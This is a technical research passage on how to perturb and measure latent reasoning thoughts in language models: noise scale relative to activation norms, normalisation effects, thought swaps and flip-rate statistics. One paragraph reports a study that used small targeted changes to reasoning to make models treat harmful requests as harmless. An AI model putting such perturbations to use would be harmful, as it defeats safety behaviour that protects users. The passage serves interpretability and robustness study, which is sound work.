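The result for swapped thoughts fits earlier evidence that some models rely little on their thoughts. Zhang and colleagues found that swapping all of Coconut's thoughts between exam questions changed 7.8% to 23.1% of answers, depending on the model, compared with 52.8% to 74.9% when written reasoning was swapped. Chang and colleagues nevertheless describe their swap as a successful transfer of a reasoning plan, because 48.3% of cases moved in the donor's direction. They do not define this measure precisely. If it is the share of cases in which the donor's answer became more likely, 48.3%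 is about what chance would produce.

Liang and Pan's small model gives clearer evidence that early thoughts matter, but Ding and colleagues could redirect a GPT-2 model by changing only its last three thoughts. There is no general rule for which thought to corrupt, so testing each position is safer.

When a model can vary its number of thoughts, experimenters also need a consistent way to number them, because the third thought may be halfway through one solution and the end of another. Ding and colleagues counted backwards from the point where each run stopped. In a small trial, the two problems had different numbers of thoughts in 27 of 48 pairs. Swapping the thoughts' keys and values together with the current hidden state succeeded in 26 of those 27.

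### The input or a deeper layer

Noise added to the input embedding can affect every layer at that position. Noise added to the residual stream before layer 10 leaves the keys and values of earlier layers clean, and later positions can still attend to them. Injecting noise at successive layers can therefore help locate the information the model relies on, but noise at a single deep layer may miss it.

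In Ding and colleagues' GPT-2 CODI model, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11, most of the information passed through layers 8 and 9. Copying the thoughts' values from those two layers produced the target answer 87.5% to 90.8% of the time. Copying them from layers 10 and 11 produced it less than 3% of the time, and from layers 0 to 7 less than 1%. Noise injected just before layer 10 would probably not affect most of the information the answer depends on.

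An experiment can also target the keys, which direct attention, separately from the values, which carry the content. When Ding and colleagues set all the thoughts' keys to zero, the original answer still scored highest in 90.0% of cases, compared with 42.5% when they set the values to zero. Noise in the input embedding corrupts both keys and values, so a changed answer could result from lost content or misdirected attention.

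Noise at the input to a latent thought's position may destroy both the incoming thought and anything the position would have added. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested what positions can add by using filler tokens, which are meaningless tokens such as dots that give a model extra positions before it answers. Every dot has the same embedding, whatever the question, yet transplanting the keys and values at the dots' positions from another problem changed 34.7% of answers. The model had gathered information about the problem at those positions through attention, and it can do the same at a latent thought's position.

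CODI offers one more choice, before or after the small network and normalisation that each thought passes through. If the experimenter adds noise before the network, the normalisation brings the result back to roughly its usual size. The content is scrambled, but the model doesn't receive an enormous vector. Noise added after the normalisation reaches the model at full strength. (These effects follow from the design, and no cited paper compares the two sites.)

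Cui and colleagues describe adding noise to the embedding, which suggests injecting it after the network. This also matches Coconut more closely. Hao and colleagues note that Coconut's hidden states have already passed through the model's final normalisation, so nothing rescales them between the noise and the next input.

### The read-out position

Large noise at the read-out position ruins the output however good the reasoning was. The residual stream is a running sum, so noise that enters at the bottom is still there at the top. In a 12-layer model, the scores for the next token are:

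scores = W · norm(e + ε + u₁ + … + u₁₂)

Here e is the clean embedding, ε is the noise, and each u is the update from one layer. If ε is much longer than the rest of the sum, the normalised vector points almost exactly in the direction of the noise. The scores then depend on the noise rather than the question, and the model produces an arbitrary token. (This derivation goes beyond the cited papers.)

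Noise injected at an earlier position reaches the read-out position only through attention, and the read-out position still starts from its own clean embedding. The values that attention reads from the noisy position are computed from a normalised copy of its residual stream, which limits their size. The noise can still do serious damage, but the model may be able to use information from elsewhere.

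In latent reasoning models, at least one token without added noise separates the last thought from the answer. Coconut's arithmetic format has two, the end marker and a short answer prefix. On ProsQA, the model also writes the start of a sentence, such as "Eva is a", before the word that answers the question. The experimenter or the model's code inserts the end marker, so the hidden state at the position of the last thought, thought 6, doesn't have to produce any token.

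Written reasoning has no such buffer. In their comparison, Cui and colleagues added noise to the last reasoning token. If the answer comes next, the model has to predict it directly from the noisy position. If an answer prefix comes next, the model has to start generating that prefix from the noisy position, unless the experimenter inserts it, and an arbitrary first token could disrupt everything after it. Either case could explain why the written-reasoning models scored far below chance on ProsQA.

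The same problem affects a comparison by Zhang and colleagues, who used small, targeted changes to make models treat harmful requests as harmless. Changes to Coconut's thoughts succeeded at most 9.6% of the time, while changes to written reasoning succeeded 11.9% to 57.9% of the time. Changing all the generated tokens succeeded every time in three of the four models. But those tokens include the answer, so the changes could act directly on the positions that produced the answer.

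A fairer comparison would keep the noise away from the read-out position in both kinds of model. In a model that writes out its reasoning, the experimenter could corrupt the result of the last equation or every reasoning token. In a latent-reasoning model, they could corrupt the last thought or all of them. Inserting the same clean answer prefix after the reasoning would let both models start their answers from clean tokens, with the same opportunity to attend to the question.

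## Choosing the size of the noise relative to activation norms

A noise scale of σ = 100 gives the size of the noise in each coordinate, and an activation has hundreds or thousands of coordinates. The same σ can overwhelm one latent thought and only mildly corrupt another, depending on how many coordinates each has and how large they usually are.

### The norm of the noise

The squared norm of the noise vector ε is a sum of d squares, one per coordinate. Each averages σ², so the total averages dσ², which gives

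‖ε‖ ≈ σ√d

With this many coordinates, the approximation holds for nearly every draw. The standard deviation of the norm is only about σ/√2, so at σ = 100 almost all noise vectors for GPT-2 have norms between 2,600 and 2,950.

Cui and colleagues give the number of coordinates and the mean norm of the thoughts they corrupted. The last three rows below are calculated from those figures.

| | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2 1B |
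|---|---|---|
| Coordinates (d) | 768 | 2,048 |
| Mean norm of a thought | 24.42 | 44.08 |
| Norm of the noise at σ = 100 | 2,771 | 4,525 |
| Norm of the noise ÷ norm of the thought (r) | 113 | 103 |
| σ ÷ norm of the thought | 4.1 | 2.3 |

The last row, which divides σ by the mean norm, understates the relative size of the noise by a factor of √d (about 28 for GPT-2 and 45 for Llama), because σ describes one coordinate and the norm describes the whole vector. The mistake is easy to make because papers tend to print the two numbers side by side. It also makes the noise look nearly twice as strong for GPT-2 as for Llama, when its relative size was about the same in both. The mistake is more misleading at small scales. For example, a σ of 1 looks like 4% of the norm of a GPT-2 thought, but it produces a noise vector 13% longer than the thought.

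A fair comparison divides σ by the typical size of one coordinate, ‖e‖/√d, which is 0.88 for GPT-2 and 0.97 for Llama, so the ratio r is close to σ in both models. Coordinates near 1 are expected for Coconut and CODI, which normalise their thoughts before feeding them back into the model. CoLaR builds its thoughts differently, and Cui and colleagues report only one mean norm per base model, so the ratio for a particular method could be well above or below 100.

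### How much of the thought survives

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any given vector. By Pythagoras, the corrupted thought e + ε has a norm of about ‖e‖√(1 + r²), and its component along the original thought is still about ‖e‖. The cosine between the clean and corrupted vectors is therefore about

1/√(1 + r²)

The cosine measures how far the vector has turned, but not how much someone could still learn from it. Information theory gives a limit on that. If a signal passes through a channel that adds Gaussian noise, each coordinate can convey at most ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits, where S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Here that ratio is 1/r², so the whole thought can convey at most

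(d/2) log₂(1 + 1/r²) bits

The following values are calculations from these two formulas, not results from Cui and colleagues.

| Ratio r | Cosine | Limit for GPT-2 | Limit for Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 384 bits | 1,024 bits |
| 10 | 0.10 | 5.5 bits | 14.7 bits |
| √d (28 for GPT-2, 45 for Llama) | 0.036 and 0.022 | 0.72 bits | 0.72 bits |
| σ = 100 (113 for GPT-2, 103 for Llama) | 0.009 and 0.010 | 0.04 bits | 0.14 bits |

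Choosing between the two names in a ProsQA question takes one bit, and picking one number out of a thousand takes about ten. At r = 1, the limit is far above both. At r = 10, the limit is 5.5 bits, which would be enough to pick one value out of about 45, even though the cosine suggests that almost nothing is left.

The cosine is misleading here because the noise is spread over every direction, while a model may need to read only one. In any single direction, the noise has a standard deviation of σ, not σ√d. At r = 10 in GPT-2, σ is 8.8, so a thought with a norm of 24.42 could still stand out clearly to a model that reads along the thought's direction. The model loses this ability at around r = √d, where σ equals the norm of the thought. Comparing σ with the norm is therefore useful for checking whether a signal along one known direction could survive.

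At σ = 100, the model mostly couldn't recover the information in its thoughts. The most favourable case would be a two-way question in which the thoughts for the two answers pointed in exactly opposite directions. Even then, an ideal classifier given one corrupted thought would choose correctly about 60% of the time in GPT-2 and 67% in Llama. If all six of Llama's thoughts carried that same signal and each received independent noise, the figure would rise to 86%. The Llama version of Coconut scored 99.40% on ProsQA under noise, so the information left in the corrupted thoughts can't explain its accuracy.

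These limits assume that whatever reads the thought has no information about which noise vector the experimenter drew. If the experimenter used one noise vector for the whole test set, every thought would shift by that vector, and a reader that had the vector could in principle subtract it. The model's weights were fixed before the noise was drawn, so they contain no information about it, but the model's answers could still vary a little with the original thought.

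### What normalisation does to very large noise

A vector a hundred times too long sounds as if it should wreck everything downstream. Normalisation probably prevents that. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, sets out the two common forms:

- LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/s + β
- RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/s

Here μ is the mean of the vector's coordinates, s is their typical size (measured around the mean in LayerNorm), and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The vectors γ and β are learned. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm and the Llama models use RMSNorm. Multiplying x by ten also multiplies s by ten, so the output stays the same. The input to attention and the feed-forward network therefore depends on the direction of the residual stream but not its length.

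Suppose the experimenter adds noise with r = 113 to a thought's input. The first layer reads a vector of ordinary size that points almost exactly along the noise, then adds its update to the stream. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that a layer can overwrite the stream only by writing a vector of similar length. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds that a layer can match its output to the average norm across tokens but not to the norm of a particular token, so its update is too small when that token's norm is unusually large. The second layer and every layer above it therefore read nearly the same noise direction as the first.

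Other positions are better protected because they read keys and values computed from the normalised copy, which stay limited in size however large σ is. The excess length doesn't carry over to later thoughts either. In Coconut, the next thought is the output of the final normalisation, which has an ordinary length even if its content is scrambled.

Raising σ from 1,000 to 10,000 along the same random direction should therefore change almost nothing, and accuracy should level off as σ grows. This is an inference from the architecture, and none of the papers cited here tests it on a latent reasoning model.

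### Is σ = 100 large enough to reach the plateau?

Accuracy levels off only if the norm of the noise is much larger than the norm of everything the layers add to the residual stream. Published norms allow a rough check.

Two papers help estimate how large GPT-2's residual stream normally becomes. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) found that its norm in GPT-2 small grows by a factor of 4.3 over the layers analysed. A thought that started at 24.42 and grew by that factor would reach about 105, and the noise is 26 times as long. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured GPT-2 Medium, a larger version, and found that the first token's norm rises to about 3,600. This is close to ten times the norm at other positions, which implies several hundred at an ordinary position. If GPT-2 small is similar, the noise is only about seven times as long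 as the stream would normally become.

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that the mean norm in Llama 3.2 1B rises from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. Noise with a norm of 4,525 is about five times the norm at layer 31. This estimate is less reliable because Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) list the model as having 16 layers in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, so the reported norms may belong to a different model.

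These estimates all come from ordinary text, and layers may write larger updates when they read noise. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, fed random vectors of typical length into the layers of GPT-2 XL. Compared with real activations, these vectors switched on about four times as many feed-forward units and produced much larger feed-forward outputs. In a simplified calculation for attention, the outputs were five times as large as normal. If the stream in GPT-2 small also grew five times as much as usual at a noisy position, the layers could add about 500 to 2,000, compared with noise of 2,771. The same adjustment to the Llama figure gives about 4,700, compared with noise of 4,525. It is therefore uncertain whether either model has reached the plateau at σ = 100.

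Length alone does not make the noisy vector very unusual for these models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that the first position in GPT-2 small has a norm more than ten times that of other positions, except in the early layers and the last one. Later positions routinely attend to this vector without trouble. Some of Cui and colleagues' results are also consistent with limited damage, since several models answered ProsQA questions almost perfectly with a noisy thought in the sequence.

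### Sweeping over σ

Cui and colleagues tested only one noise level, so their results can't show where accuracy starts to fall or whether it levels off. A sweep over σ could show both. Because σ means different things for different vectors, the levels are easier to compare if the experimenter chooses values of r, say 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000, and converts them with

σ = r‖e‖/√d

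That is 0.88r for GPT-2 and 0.97r for Llama. The experimenter should draw one random direction for each question and reuse it at every noise level, so that only the length of the noise vector changes, then repeat the sweep with new directions.

If the inference about normalisation is right, the model should give the same answer to almost every question at r = 300 and r = 1,000. This is a stricter test than equal accuracy, because accuracy can stay the same while different questions go wrong. If answers keep changing at those levels, the length of the vector is itself affecting them, perhaps through a numerical problem such as overflow. If accuracy reaches its lowest level by r = 3, σ = 100 was far more noise than the test required.

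Baroni and colleagues released models that would allow a more direct test of the mechanism. They removed normalisation from GPT-2 by replacing s with a fixed average and fine-tuning the model. Without normalisation, a vector that is a hundred times too long stays that long when it enters attention, so the damage to other positions should keep growing with σ instead of levelling off. They also released control models that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept their normalisation. For GPT-2 small, the two versions have similar prediction losses on web text, 3.08 without normalisation and 3.01 with it. An experimenter could add noise to an ordinary token in each version and compare the effect on later tokens, without training a latent reasoning model.

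Sweeps over deeper layers need a different σ for each layer. The norm of the stream grows 4.3-fold in GPT-2 small, so noise that matches it at the first layer analysed would be less than a quarter of it at the last. An experimenter who kept σ fixed might then conclude that late layers matter less, when the noise there was only weaker relative to the stream. The size of the problem depends on the model, since *Intrinsic Structure* reports growth of 4.4 times for Qwen3 8B but only 1.5 times for Gemma 2 2B.

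The mean norm should also come from the positions that will receive the noise. In a sequence of 20 tokens, a first token with ten times the usual norm would raise the average by 45%. Heimersheim notes that, apart from first tokens and end-of-text markers, the stream's norm varies little between inputs, so an average over the remaining positions is a reasonable guide.

### Noise in causal tracing

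Researchers had a convention for scaling noise before latent reasoning models existed. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Its method, causal tracing, adds noise to the embeddings of a sentence's subject so that the model can no longer complete the fact. It then restores clean activations one at a time to see which ones recover the correct completion.

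*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* sets the standard deviation of the noise to three times that of the token embeddings. Over 1,000 facts, with ten noise draws each, this noise lowered the average probability of the correct word from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring the single most effective activation at the subject's last token raised the average to 19.5%.

Scaling the noise to the embeddings lets the method work across models. For GPT-J, Meng and colleagues used a noise level of 0.025 to match its smaller embeddings. That is 4,000 times smaller than Cui and colleagues' σ of 100, but only 35 to 40 times smaller relative to the vectors, because causal tracing has an r of about 3 (assuming the embeddings average close to zero). Researchers still scale the noise this way, for instance in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

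Meng and colleagues also found that noise at one times the standard deviation, which is about as long as the embedding, had very little effect on GPT-2 XL. That makes sense given how much information survives at r = 1. The result at r = 3 is more surprising. GPT-2 XL has 1,600 coordinates, so I calculate that up to 122 bits could survive, and identifying one token out of 50,000 takes fewer than 16. The model nevertheless lost most of its confidence in the right answer. Evidently a model can lose the ability to use a vector's content long before the noise removes that content. A tiny limit on the surviving information is therefore enough to show that the content is gone, but a large limit doesn't show that the model can still use it.

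Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, later argued that this kind of noise can distort the results of causal tracing. They compared it with replacing the subject with a similar one, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower" to "The Colosseum". When they traced facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as replacement did, including a clear peak around layer 16 that was barely visible with replacement.

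Zhang and Nanda found a possible reason in GPT-2 small. They used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Certain attention heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, these heads attended just as strongly to the new correct name. When they added noise instead, the heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Putting back the clean values of an earlier group of heads fully restored the model's preference for the correct name after a swap, but restored only about half of it after noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the model's mechanism for choosing the name, as well as removing information about the names.

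Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not dismiss earlier results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave sharper peaks than noise did. They recommend replacement where possible, and noise when no suitable substitute exists. Since these problems appeared at an r of about 3, choosing a σ well below 100 is not enough to avoid them.

### Norm-matched replacement

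Instead of adding noise to a thought, the experimenter can discard the thought and put a random vector of the same length in its place:

ẽ = ‖e‖ · z/‖z‖

Here z is a vector of independent Gaussian numbers. Its direction doesn't depend on the thought, so the direction of the replacement carries no information about the thought. Only the replacement's length can still carry such information, and using the average norm for every question would remove that too. Additive noise can only approach this result, and at σ = 100 it does so by making the vector about a hundred times too long.

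A paper that uses "noise with the same norm as the thought" needs to state whether it added the noise to the thought or replaced the thought with it, because these are very different experiments. Adding the noise gives a vector that has a cosine of 0.71 with the original, and Meng and colleagues' results suggest that this may hardly affect the model's output. Replacing the thought with noise removes all of its content.

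Replacement also leaves the position able to compute. At an ordinary length, the layers' updates are large enough to change the stream, so the position can still gather information from the question through attention and make it available to later tokens. Under enormous noise those updates are negligible, which silences the position as well as erasing the thought. If a model kept its accuracy under norm-matched replacement but lost it at σ = 100, it probably wasn't relying on the content of the thought. It may have needed the extra computation at that position, or the long vector may have done some other damage. (This too is an inference from the architecture.)

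Jin and colleagues used norm-matched noise in the experiments described earlier, and by the end of training this noise hardly changed their latent models' ProsQA answers. Oversized noise therefore does not explain the accuracy that Cui and colleagues found on ProsQA.

A vector of normal length can still have an unusual direction, like the random vectors that activated too many units in Heimersheim and Turner's experiment. Meng and colleagues used a closer imitation, drawing noise with the same mean and covariance as real token embeddings so that it favoured the same directions. This noise still disrupted the model enough for causal tracing to work.

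### Rotation at fixed norm

Norm-matched replacement replaces the whole vector. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) used a graded version that rotates a vector away from its original direction without changing its length.

One study of written reasoning ran a model on each GSM8K question twice, once writing out its steps and once when told to give only the final number. The study then copied a single activation from the written reasoning into the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue. Llama 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of questions correctly when told to answer directly, but for 99.5% of questions at least one of these transplants led to the right answer.

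To check that the content of the activation was responsible, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced each transplanted vector h with

h̃ = ‖h‖(αĥ + √(1 − α²) û)

where ĥ is the direction of h and û is a random direction perpendicular to it. Because α² and 1 − α² add up to one, h̃ always has the same norm as h, and α is the cosine between them. They applied this to about 65,000 transplants that had originally worked, from 100 questions. The middle column below is a calculation of how much additive noise would produce the same cosine, r = √(1/α² − 1).

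| Cosine α | Additive noise with the same cosine | Transplants that still gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r = 0 | 100.0% |
| 0.75 | r = 0.88 | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | r = 1.73 | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | r = 3.87 | 33.3% |
| 0 | no finite r | 20.7% |

The vector's length is the same in every row, so the fall comes entirely from the change in direction. This control is especially useful here because the transplants went into the read-out position, where very large additive noise at any layer would have made the next token arbitrary. The gradual decline also shows that the model could often use a vector rotated by 60 degrees (α = 0.5).

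Mehrafarin and colleagues take the 20.7% at α = 0 as the share of the effect that any perturbation would produce, but it may include other effects. The model can write up to 400 tokens after the transplant, so a random vector might succeed by disrupting the instruction to skip the steps. The test also included only transplants that had worked, so questions with many successful transplants count for more. Llama may have been able to answer some of those questions directly. Its accuracy on the same questions with no transplant, weighted in the same way, would show how many.

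The same formula would work on latent thoughts, and at α = 0 it amounts to norm-matched replacement. It could also separate the effect of length from the effect of lost content, which none of the experiments described so far has done. Additive noise at r = 3.87 and a rotation to α = 0.25 turn a thought equally far from its original direction, but the additive noise also makes it four times as long. If the two lowered accuracy by different amounts, the extra length would be the likely cause.

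## Measuring the effect: accuracy, changed answers and probabilities

Most papers measure the effect of noise by comparing the model's accuracy with and without it. However, noise can change many answers while accuracy stays the same, and it can shift the model's probabilities without changing any answers.

### Points lost and share retained

The accuracy drop is clean accuracy minus accuracy under noise, in percentage points. The retained share is accuracy under noise divided by clean accuracy. Cui and colleagues report neither, but both follow from their GSM8K scores:

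| Method | Supervision | Llama: points lost | Llama: share retained | GPT-2: points lost | GPT-2: share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | Weak | 16.4 | 56% | 30.3 | 11% |
| CODI | Weak | 28.1 | 49% | 34.7 | 20% |
| SIM-CoT | Strong | 46.0 | 18% | 35.2 | 17% |
| CoLaR | Strong | 21.9 | 13% | 15.6 | 15% |

Accuracy points lost and the share of accuracy retained can rank models differently. With Llama, CoLaR loses fewer points than CODI but retains a much smaller share of its accuracy without noise. That accuracy was only 25.23%, so CoLaR had fewer points to lose.

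On arithmetic, only Llama's retained shares support Cui and colleagues' claim that weak supervision leaves more shortcut behaviour. With GPT-2, one weakly supervised method retains the most and the other the least. Sampling error is roughly 3 to 5 points on each GPT-2 share, assuming noise rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one. Coconut is therefore clearly below CODI, but CoLaR could be level with either. Cui and colleagues chose GPT-2 Coconut on GSM8K for a later experiment because it had the "weakest shortcut behavior".

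Some answers that are right under noise may have been wrong without it, so a retained share of 56% doesn't mean that 56% of the originally correct answers stayed correct.

### Choosing a floor

The retained share treats 0% as the worst possible score, which makes little sense on ProsQA, where guessing scores 50%. A normalised drop corrects for this:

normalised drop = (clean − noised) / (clean − floor)

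The normalised drop is 0 if noise has no effect on accuracy and 1 if accuracy falls to the floor. On ProsQA, noise lowers the accuracy of the Llama version of CoLaR from 98.20% to 60.92%. The model keeps 62% of its original accuracy, but because the floor is 50%, the normalised drop is 0.77. It has therefore lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

The floor can be chance, in which case the normalised drop measures how much of the model's total ability disappears under noise, or the direct-answer baseline, in which case it measures how much of the benefit of latent reasoning disappears. For the Llama version of CODI on GSM8K, the normalised drop is 0.51 with a floor of zero and 1.10 with a floor of 30.1%, the direct-answer accuracy that Dilgren and Wiegreffe measured. A value above 1 means that accuracy fell below the floor.

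The direct-answer baseline comes from a separately trained model, which may be better or worse at answering directly than the model under test. The formula also becomes unstable when clean accuracy is close to the floor. With the same baseline, Llama Coconut's normalised drop is 2.4, and CoLaR's is −4.5 because its clean accuracy is below the baseline. Such ratios can also be very uncertain in small samples. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) reports a ratio of this kind of 7.8% on 58 questions, with a 95% interval from −15.2% to 28.6%. Chance is the safer floor for comparing methods, and the raw accuracies should appear alongside the ratio.

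### How gains and losses cancel

The flip rate counts every changed answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another. Suppose a model answers ten questions with and without noise:

| Clean answer | Answer under noise | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | A different wrong answer | 1 |
| Wrong | The same wrong answer | 2 |

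Accuracy is 60% both times, because the one loss and the one gain cancel. The flip rate is 30%.

Papers define flips differently. Li and colleagues use a formula that counts any change of answer, as this section does. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, exclude changes from one wrong answer to another, which would make the rate in this example 20%. They studied compressed language models, and their flip rates on MMLU would have been 43% higher with those changes included.

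Gains and losses balance even though a wrong answer on a four-option question has two other wrong options to move to and only one right one. Dutta and colleagues explain that models are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so a disturbance changes a larger share of them. In Llama 2 70B, the average gap in probability between the top two options was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One form of compression changed 5.0% of the model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

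### The swap experiment

When Zhang and colleagues swapped reasoning between MMLU questions, gains and losses cancelled out in much the same way. They used 1,000 random four-option test questions and four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models reasoned either in five Coconut thoughts or in at most five numbered written steps.

Zhang and colleagues stored each model's reasoning for every question. They then shuffled the questions, gave each one the reasoning from another, and let the model continue as if that reasoning were its own. They used the same shuffle in every run.

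| Model | Written steps: accuracy | Written steps: answers changed | Coconut thoughts: accuracy | Coconut thoughts: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

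Llama 3 8B changed 179 answers when its Coconut thoughts were swapped for those from another question, yet its number of correct answers went from 609 to 610. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many answers changed from wrong to right, but there can have been at most 90, with at most 89 changing from right to wrong. The changed answers suggest that the thoughts had some influence, which accuracy alone would not show, but the model did no better with its own thoughts than with another question's.

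When the written steps were swapped with another question's, two models' accuracy fell to about 25%. A model that always gave the other question's answer would score about the same. This is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues do not report how often models gave that answer.

The swap may not have caused all of the changed answers. The models often ignored the required answer format after latent reasoning, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o work out which option each answer meant. Any inconsistency in its judgements would add to the flip rate. The 75.2% for Llama 2 7B may be an error, since it is identical to Qwen's score and far above the 39.7% that Llama 2 scored with latent thoughts.

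A model that stays accurate when its latent thoughts are replaced with ones from other problems may still fail when they are replaced with noise. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, tested RoT, a model whose latent thoughts come from images of written solutions. Its accuracy on arithmetic problems was 0.43 normally and 0.42 with thoughts from other problems, but 0.01 with norm-matched random vectors. RoT's accuracy depended on having vectors that resembled latent thoughts, but hardly on which problem they came from.

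### How many answers would change anyway?

Even without an intervention, a model may give different answers when run twice, because small rounding differences build up during the computation. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran Llama 3.1 8B with identical settings on about 25,000 benchmark questions, and 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changing the hardware or software raised this to as much as 2.8%.

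An experimenter can measure this background rate by running the whole procedure with σ set to zero. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) uses an equivalent control for swaps. It puts a model's own thoughts back in place and subtracts any effect from the result of the real swap. Without such a control, a flip rate of 3% could be almost entirely background.

For longer answers, the flip rate also depends on what counts as the same answer. *Reasoning or Just Prompting?* (2026) swapped latent thoughts between molecules in a chemistry model. Only 16.5% of the model's written descriptions stayed identical, but the average quality score of the descriptions barely changed. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) added Gaussian noise to the thoughts of a model that writes programs. As σ rose from 0 to 3, the share of exact text matches fell from 97.3% to 27.8%, while the share of problems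 solved fell only from 86.0% to 83.6%.

### Changes in probability

An answer changes only when another option overtakes it, so accuracy and flip rate both miss smaller effects. Probabilities can reveal them. The simplest measure is the fall in the log-probability of an answer a:

fall = log p_clean(a) − log p_noised(a)

When an answer contains several tokens, the experimenter feeds them to the model one at a time, regardless of what the model would have written (teacher forcing), and adds up their log-probabilities.

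KL divergence compares the whole clean distribution p with the noised distribution q, summing over all possible next tokens v:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

Li and colleagues calculate this at each token of the correct answer and take the average.

The following invented examples use questions with two possible answers and natural logarithms:

| Probability of the right answer | Does the answer change? | Fall in log-probability | KL divergence |
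|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 → 0.60 | No | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.51 → 0.49 | Yes | 0.04 | 0.0008 |
| 0.30 → 0.45 | No | −0.41 | 0.05 |

In the first row, the model loses most of its confidence but keeps its answer. In the second, the answer changes even though the probabilities barely move. In the third, noise makes the right answer more likely, so the fall in its log-probability is negative. KL divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether noise made the right answer more or less likely.

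Neither measure has an upper limit, so a few questions can dominate the mean. Averaging over tokens can also hide an effect. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, the answer "gerpus" consists of the tokens "ger", "p" and "us", and the first largely determines the other two. If noise affects only the first token, the average over all three is a third of the effect on that token.

KL divergence doesn't directly show how many answers changed. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with the originals. The share of positions where the most likely token changed grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence, but the conversion factor varied fourfold between models and datasets. Total variation, which is half the sum of |p(v) − q(v)|, tracked the changes much more closely. The median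 ratio of the share of changed positions to total variation was 1.05. Total variation would be a useful addition to noise tests, although Felicio mainly altered the models' weights and counted individual tokens rather than complete answers.

### Sampling error and paired tests

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions it could have asked. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy p on n questions as

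SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this. For the 1,319 questions in GSM8K, it is about 2.4 points at an accuracy of 27%. For the 500 in ProsQA, it is 2.7 points at 89% and 4.4 points at 50%. (The formula breaks down near 0% and 100%.)

These margins apply to single scores. The clean and noised runs use the same questions, so comparing them question by question gives a smaller margin on the change in accuracy. For Llama 3 8B in the swap experiment, that margin is at most 2.6 points, compared with 4.3 if the two scores came from different questions. The published results therefore can't rule out a loss of about 2 points.

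McNemar's test uses only the questions whose score changed. Let b be the number of losses and c the number of gains. If noise doesn't affect accuracy overall, each changed score is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, as in b + c tosses of a fair coin. Kübler and colleagues use an exact one-sided version, which gives the probability of at least b losses under that assumption.

The test works on some published results even without the individual answers. On ProsQA, the Llama versions of CODI and SIM-CoT answered every question correctly without noise, so noise could only make correct answers wrong. CODI got 2 questions wrong with noise, which has a probability of 1/4 under the coin-toss assumption. SIM-CoT got 12 wrong, which has a probability of 1/4,096. SIM-CoT's drop is therefore very unlikely to be chance, though it is only 2.4 points.

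In the swap experiment, Falcon's loss of 3.4 points has a probability of at most 1.5%, no matter how its changed answers split between gains and losses. For Qwen's 1.4 points, the probability ranges from 11% to less than 0.01% depending on that split, and publishing b and c would allow readers to calculate it exactly.

McNemar's test can only detect a change in accuracy. If an intervention made 89 correct answers wrong and 90 wrong answers correct, the test would show no evidence of harm, even though 179 answers had changed.

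### Repeated noise draws

Injected noise adds a second source of chance, since another random vector might have produced different answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the variation between a model's repeated answers to one question from the variation between questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the first. The same applies to noise draws, so ten draws per question improve the estimate for those questions but can't replace a larger test set.

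In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and answering four times cuts it by half. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds.

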